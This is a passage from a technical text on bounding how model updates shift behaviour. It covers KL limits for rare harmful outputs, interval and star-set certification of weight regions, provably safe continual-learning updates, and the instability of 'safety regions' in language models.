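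Rare behaviour needs a different calculation, because a small change in probability can be a large change in frequency. Suppose an update raises the probability of a harmful answer from one in a million to one in a thousand and leaves the relative probabilities of all other answers unchanged. The KL divergence from new to old is

0.001 ln(0.001/0.000001) + 0.999 ln(0.999/0.999999) ≈ 0.0059 nats.

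The KL divergence in the other direction is about 0.001. Both values are below the 0.01 that TRPO allows in a single step. Over a million answers, the update would increase the expected number of harmful ones from 1 to 1,000. With β = 0.05, the penalty would be about 0.0003, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer.

By the same formula, if the KL divergence from new to old on a prompt is at most 0.0059 nats, no behaviour with an original probability of one in a million can rise above about one in a thousand. Keeping it below one in 100,000 would require a limit of about 0.000014 nats for the whole answer.

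Such small values are hard to verify by sampling. A behaviour with a probability of one in a thousand has a 61% chance of not appearing in 500 sampled answers, and the estimated KL divergence would then omit most of that behaviour's contribution.

These guarantees also cover only the prompts where the limit holds. An average can be small even when the outputs for a few prompts change a lot. For example, if one prompt in 10,000 has a KL divergence of 10 nats and the others have zero, the average is 0.001 nats. The average excludes prompts outside the training set. The same weights produce the answers to those prompts, so training can change those answers without increasing the measured KL divergence.

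## Certified regions of weight space

A certified region is a set of weight settings that provably all have a property chosen in advance, such as 90% accuracy on a task. An update that stays inside the region preserves the property, whatever data or algorithm produced the update. Certifying a region is an alternative to limiting KL divergence on the training prompts.

The proof must cover infinitely many networks at once. The simplest method is interval propagation, which replaces each uncertain number with a lower and an upper limit and carries both through the network.

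### Interval propagation over weights

Suppose a ReLU unit with weights 0.5 and −0.3 receives the input (1, 2), and the network multiplies the unit's activation by an output weight of 2. Each of the three weights may move by up to 0.1.

1. At the original weights, the pre-activation is 0.5 × 1 − 0.3 × 2 = −0.1. The first weight can move it by 0.1 × 1 and the second by 0.1 × 2, so it lies in [−0.4, 0.2].
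2. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so we can apply it to both ends. The activation lies in [0, 0.2].
3. The output weight lies in [1.9, 2.1]. The smallest possible product is 0 and the largest is 0.2 × 2.1, so the output lies in [0, 0.42].

The original output is 0 because the unit is off. The interval includes the updates that switch it on, which a first-order estimate would miss.

For whole layers, it is faster to store each interval as a centre and a radius. If an activation is h ± r and the weights are W ± ε, the radius of the next pre-activation is

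|W| r + ε |h| + ε r,

summed over the inputs. These are the three terms of the exact recursion for the worked network, with absolute values in place of signed numbers. This version can be slightly wider. In the example it gives [−0.02, 0.42].

Interval propagation gives exact bounds on the worked network. If every entry of W₁ may move by up to 0.2, the output lies in [0.6, 31.4], and both ends are attainable. If the other class's logit is always 0, the method proves that the chosen class stays the same for any movement below 0.5, which is the true limit. The margin bound of Tsai and colleagues guaranteed this only up to about 0.0045. The intervals are exact here because no later weight is negative, so no two effects can cancel.

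### Why intervals widen with depth

In most networks, effects do cancel, and intervals cannot represent this. Suppose an uncertain weight puts an activation somewhere in [1, 1.2]. The next layer makes two copies of it, and the layer after that subtracts one copy from the other, so the result is always 0. But interval propagation stores only the range of each copy, not the fact that the copies are equal, so it allows one to be 1.2 while the other is 1, and gives [−0.2, 0.2].

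This error builds up because each layer combines many activations that depend on the same earlier weights. Even a layer whose own weights are fixed multiplies equal input radii by the row sums of its absolute weights. For the earlier 100×100 matrix with entries of ±0.1, each row sum is 10, so four such layers make equal intervals 10,000 times as wide. Interval bounds, like products of spectral norms, can therefore grow exponentially with depth even when the actual shifts do not.

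### Certificates for single images

One remedy is to carry formulas forward instead of ranges. *Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations* (Weng, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) bounds each logit above and below by a linear function of the changed weights. In the copying example, both copies have the same formula, so their difference is exactly 0.

The method must approximate ReLU units that may switch on or off. For example, if the pre-activation z lies in [−0.4, 0.2], the activation lies between the parallel lines z/3 and (z + 0.4)/3, so the method uses these lines in place of ReLU. It then calculates the lowest possible margin when no weight changes by more than ε. This margin falls as ε grows, so bisection finds the largest ε that keeps it positive.

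Weng and colleagues compared these certified limits with an attack that changes one layer to make the network misclassify chosen images while still classifying most others correctly. The table gives their results for a ten-layer network that recognises handwritten digits.

| Changed layer | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 (last) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified limit on any weight's change | 0.000002 | 0.000026 | 0.0003 | 0.0083 |
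| Largest change in the attack | 0.042 | 0.048 | 0.052 | 0.073 |

The certified limit is about 9 times smaller than the weight change the attack needed in the last layer, and 21,000 times smaller in layer 7. From the last layer to layer 7, the change the attack needed fell only 1.7-fold, while the certified limit fell about 4,000-fold. Weng and colleagues read the shared decrease as evidence that earlier layers are more vulnerable, but most of the fall in the certified limit probably comes from the approximation, which they agree becomes looser as it passes through more layers.

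When several layers change, the method uses interval propagation instead. The published formula for the lower limit in this case adds a term that it should subtract. For a weight of 2 ± 0.1 and a fixed activation of 1, the formula gives 2.1 instead of 1.9.

Weng and colleagues also used the limits to guide compression, by keeping each rounded weight within a set distance of its original value. This raised the accuracy of an eight-layer network by around 10%. They usually set this distance to the median certified limit over 100 training images, so the certificate did not apply to about half of those images.

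### ModelStar

*ModelStar* (Zubair, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) keeps more information about how the same weight changes affect different activations. It represents the possible activations as a star set, which contains the points reached from a central point by moving along fixed directions within linear limits. In the first example, the pre-activation is −0.1 + a + 2b, where a and b are the changes in the two weights and neither exceeds 0.1 in size. Later layers with fixed weights transform this formula but preserve its dependence on a and b.

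For one changed layer and one fixed input, the star set describes that layer's output exactly. If later layers change too, the formula contains products of uncertain quantities. A star set cannot represent these products, so the method uses a larger set that contains every possible output. The method also approximates ReLU units that may switch. Star methods typically require the activation to be at least 0 and at least z, which is tighter than the lower line z/3.

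ModelStar is now part of NNV, a free verification tool described in *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026). NNV's tutorial *Weight Perturbation (ModelStar)* compares ModelStar with the two older methods on 100 images of handwritten digits. The network has six weight matrices, and only one changes at a time. The size of the change is given as a percentage of the difference between the layer's largest and smallest weights.

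| Layer | Change | ModelStar | Weng and colleagues | Tsai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.1% | 100 | 99 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.2% | 69 | 13 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.1% | 100 | 99 | 89 |
| 5 | 0.2% | 92 | 41 | 12 |
| 6 (last) | 0.5% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 6 (last) | 1.0% | 83 | 83 | 83 |

The three methods agree on the last layer, where there is no later layer to approximate. Their results differ more in layer 4 than in layer 5. When a method cannot verify an image in one of the earlier layers, the image's classification may still be safe, or some permitted change may alter it.

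A change of 0.2% is about the largest rounding error with 8 bits per weight. With 4 bits and one grid for the whole layer, the largest error is 3.1%. Compression also usually rounds every layer. ModelStar accepts changes to several layers, but NNV reports that it then verifies fewer images. Tumlin and colleagues add that wide layers slow the calculation because the star set needs many more directions. The tool does not yet model rounding in a compressed network's arithmetic.

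In *Star based Reachability Analysis of Interval Neural Networks*, Bondalakunta and Prabhakar developed a related method for ReLU networks whose weights and biases are all intervals.

### Boxes for a sequence of tasks

Finding a useful region, unlike verifying a given one, requires evaluating the bound many times, so researchers have used interval propagation, which gives looser bounds but takes less compute. Its regions are boxes, with a separate interval for each weight.

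*Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues, 2022) applied this to continual learning, in which a model learns one task after another and may forget the earlier ones. For each task, its algorithm, InterContiNet, first trains the centres of the intervals in the usual way. It then holds the centres fixed and shrinks the intervals until the worst-case accuracy on the task reaches a chosen fraction of the actual accuracy. The box for each new task must lie inside the box for the previous one, so every earlier guarantee remains valid.

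For example, the network reached 95.3% accuracy on its first task, classifying pictures of clothing. With the fraction set to 95%, its accuracy on that task's training data could never fall below 95% × 95.3%, or about 90.5%. With the fraction set to 5%, the guaranteed minimum was only about 4.8%, but the accuracy stayed above 90% throughout the experiment. A network may therefore retain a task well under a weak guarantee, but the guarantee still allows a much larger loss later.

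On five tasks from CIFAR-10, with the model told which task each image belonged to, InterContiNet averaged 72.6% accuracy. Learning without Forgetting, which penalises changes in outputs instead of weights, averaged 93.0% but offers no guarantee. InterContiNet excludes batch normalisation, a common component of image classifiers that rescales activations using running averages from training. Later training can change these averages in ways the intervals do not cover.

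### Provably safe updates

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, separate the certified region from any particular way of training. Let φ(θ, x, y) score a model with weights θ on an input x with correct answer y, where lower is better. They define a locally invariant domain as a connected set T of weight settings that contains the current weights and satisfies

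E[φ(θ′, x, y)] ≤ δ for every θ′ in T.

The expectation E averages over one fixed distribution of inputs and answers. In the experiments, the score is the error, so δ = 0.1 requires at least 90% accuracy everywhere in T.

The set that contains only the current weights meets the definition if the model is accurate enough, but it allows no update. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore look for the largest region. Finding it is intractable for arbitrary shapes, so they restrict the search to simple shapes and use boxes in their implementation.

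For each example, interval propagation gives a range for every logit. If the lowest value for the correct class is above the highest value for every other class, no weight setting in the box can misclassify that example. The share of examples that pass this test is a lower bound on accuracy for every weight setting in the box. Calculating it takes at most about four times as much computation as running the network normally.

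The search then maximises

size of T + λ(δ − worst-case score),

where λ sets the penalty for breaking the constraint. It alternates between two steps. One adjusts the ends of the intervals to increase this total, and the other raises λ when the worst-case score exceeds δ and lowers it otherwise. The published update rules have the opposite signs. Accuracy jumps when an answer changes and so has no useful derivative, which is why the search uses the probability of the correct class instead. The final check uses accuracy itself, so a poor search gives a smaller region but not a false certificate.

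The largest box is not necessarily the most useful. In one run, the box was still growing after 1,000 steps, but the boxes that allowed the best performance on the next task came early. The search had enlarged the box by widening the intervals of weights that barely affected the output, while keeping the important weights almost fixed. The researchers therefore save several boxes during the search and choose among them when the next task arrives.

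They also tried choosing in advance which weights to freeze, on the digit tasks described below. With an ordinary search, accuracy on the second task was 20%. When they used a few examples of that task to find its most important weights, left those free, and froze 82.5% of all weights, accuracy averaged 73%. Without such examples, the best average was 39%. The results varied widely across the 15 runs, but they suggest a region needs to be wide in the directions the next update will use.

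### Keeping an update inside the region

To keep the weights inside the box after an update, we move any weight that falls outside its interval to the nearest end. For the interval [0.4, 0.6], a proposed value of 0.75 becomes 0.6. This is a projection, because it gives the closest point in the box to the proposed weights.

The projection works with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or any other source of updates. When there are several earlier tasks, the weights must lie in the intersection of their boxes, which is also a box. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues project the weights during training, so that later steps can adapt to the limits. Projecting only once at the end would keep the guarantee but might undo much of what the model had learned.

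The guarantee does not cover performance on the new task. If the box contains no weights that perform well on that task, the projected model will be safe by the chosen standard but will not learn it.

### From samples to a distribution

The definition concerns an average over a whole distribution, but we can only test a sample. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore require a safety allowance. For N independent samples and a score between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives an allowance of

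√(ln(1/β) / (2N)),

where β is the accepted probability that the guarantee is wrong. With 1,000 samples and β = 0.05, this is 3.9 percentage points, so a worst-case accuracy of 90% on the sample certifies 86.1%. With 10,000 samples, the allowance is 1.2 points.

The paper states this correction for one updated model. It also covers the entire region if we apply it to each example's worst-case score over the region, because the average of those scores then limits the error of every model in it. But the samples must not be used to choose the region, or the result may be too optimistic. The paper calls for data held out from training, yet its published algorithm uses the same data set to train the model and to find the region. Choosing among several saved boxes also requires a larger allowance, which rises from 3.9 to 5.1 points for ten boxes.

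### Results on images

The digit experiments divided MNIST into five tasks with two digits each. The network had two convolutional layers and one final layer, and all of them could change. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested three versions of the problem and plotted the certified and observed accuracies without listing their values:

- When the model knew which pair of digits to choose from, all the continual learning methods retained the earlier tasks.
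- When it had to choose among all the digits seen so far, average accuracy fell as tasks were added. The certified method was competitive with the others.
- When it had to tell odd digits from even ones, the certified method was again competitive on average and remembered the first task better.

InterContiNet's intervals often collapsed, leaving little room for further learning. It was also slower, taking about 52 seconds to find the region for two tasks, compared with 13 for the new method. Ordinary training took 16 seconds in total.

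Storing up to 15,000 old examples helped because the researchers could then calculate a new box around the current weights when the old one became too restrictive. In the version with all the digits, this outperformed A-GEM, an established method that also stores examples.

The CIFAR-10 experiment used ResNet18, training the whole network on the first task and only the last layer afterwards. When the model had to tell animals from vehicles, its observed accuracy was consistently higher than that of the other methods, but its certified accuracy was lower than their observed accuracy. The certificate still has value because the other methods guarantee nothing, but the lower figure shows how much accuracy it leaves unprotected. Every method still had great difficulty choosing among all the classes.

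### Results on text

The language experiments used embeddings, the vectors a language model produces to represent a text. The researchers kept five language models fixed, including ones from OpenAI and Voyage AI, and trained a linear layer on their embeddings to detect hate speech in the Jigsaw data set. They certified a box for this layer and then updated it on five other hate-speech data sets.

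This set-up avoids the main weakness of interval propagation. Each text's embedding is fixed and each logit has its own row of weights, so the worst-case logits are exact and can all occur together. For example, suppose an embedding has 1,000 entries of size 0.03 and the margin is 1. If every weight can move by up to ε, the margin can fall by up to 2 × 30 × ε, so the answer cannot change when ε is below about 0.017.

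The certified boxes guaranteed accuracy on Jigsaw that the researchers call non-trivial after any permitted update, and the observed accuracy was higher than the guarantee. Restricting the updates sometimes slightly reduced accuracy on the new data, but in other cases the result matched or exceeded a baseline trained without certified limits.

The certificate used balanced accuracy, which weights each class equally, so the rarer class needs enough examples. With 900 ordinary comments and 100 hateful ones, the allowance at 95% confidence is about 6.5 points, compared with 3.9 for an even split.

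In a similar experiment on sentiment, the linear layer learned to label English texts as negative, neutral or positive, and the researchers then updated it on other languages. With several embedding models, accuracy on the new language was comparable to that of a baseline without guarantees, and occasionally better. The certified accuracy on English was again lower than the observed accuracy but high enough to be informative.

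### What the certificate covers

These certificates guarantee average performance on one distribution. A model with a certified accuracy of 90% can still be wrong on any tenth of the inputs, including ones that it answered correctly before the update. Each example that passed the worst-case test is individually guaranteed, but new inputs are not. If users start to send different kinds of input, the certified average no longer applies.

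Rare failures are especially hard to certify by sampling. Reducing the margin of error from Hoeffding's inequality to 0.1 percentage points takes about 1.5 million samples at 95% confidence. With a bound designed for rare events, about 3,000 samples are enough to certify a failure rate below one in a thousand, but only if every sample passes the worst-case test.

The experiments also do not certify open-ended text. The definition allows any score, including one for harmful answers, but certifying a score requires calculating its worst case over the whole region. For a long answer, that calculation would have to cover every text that a changed token could lead to. The paper's interval method also requires activation functions that never decrease, a condition GELU does not meet, and it would need additional rules for attention.

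### Early layers that barely move

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues acknowledge that interval propagation gives looser bounds in deeper and wider networks. An interval in an early layer passes through more layers and so widens the output more. The search compensates by making the early intervals very narrow. In a sufficiently deep network, the early layers are effectively frozen, and only the last few can learn.

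Suppose a network has five layers with activations of similar size, and each later layer makes intervals ten times as wide. A weight interval in the first layer then widens the output 10,000 times as much as an equal interval in the last. For both to use the same share of the margin, the first-layer interval must be 10,000 times narrower.

This limits what the method could do for language models, even though each evaluation takes little compute. MEMIT, for example, made its edits in layers 4 to 8 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. A box that allows almost no change to those layers would block such edits, even harmless ones.

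### Safety regions in larger models

Research on larger models has used the term "safety region" differently, to mean a subset of the weights that appears to control safe behaviour. Researchers hope that freezing these weights would prevent fine-tuning from undoing safety training. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) tested four ways of finding such weights in language models with about 2 to 13 billion weights.

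Li and colleagues ran each method with ten sets of harmful requests and measured how much the ten resulting regions overlapped. The overlap score was the number of components in all ten regions divided by the number in at least one, so identical regions would score 1. They could not reproduce the published results of a method that selects whole layers. The other three methods mostly scored between 0.28 and 0.72, although one scored 0.01 on a Mistral model. When they removed weights that also mattered for harmless requests, the scores fell to 0.37 or less.

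They conclude that current methods do not reliably find a stable region. The measure is strict, though. If 80% of each region were common to all ten and the rest of each appeared in no other, the score would be only 0.29. Ten randomly chosen sets of 1% of the weights would score almost zero, so the methods find something that the data sets share.

Even a perfectly stable region would not provide a certificate. Fine-tuning the other weights could still change the activations that the frozen ones receive.
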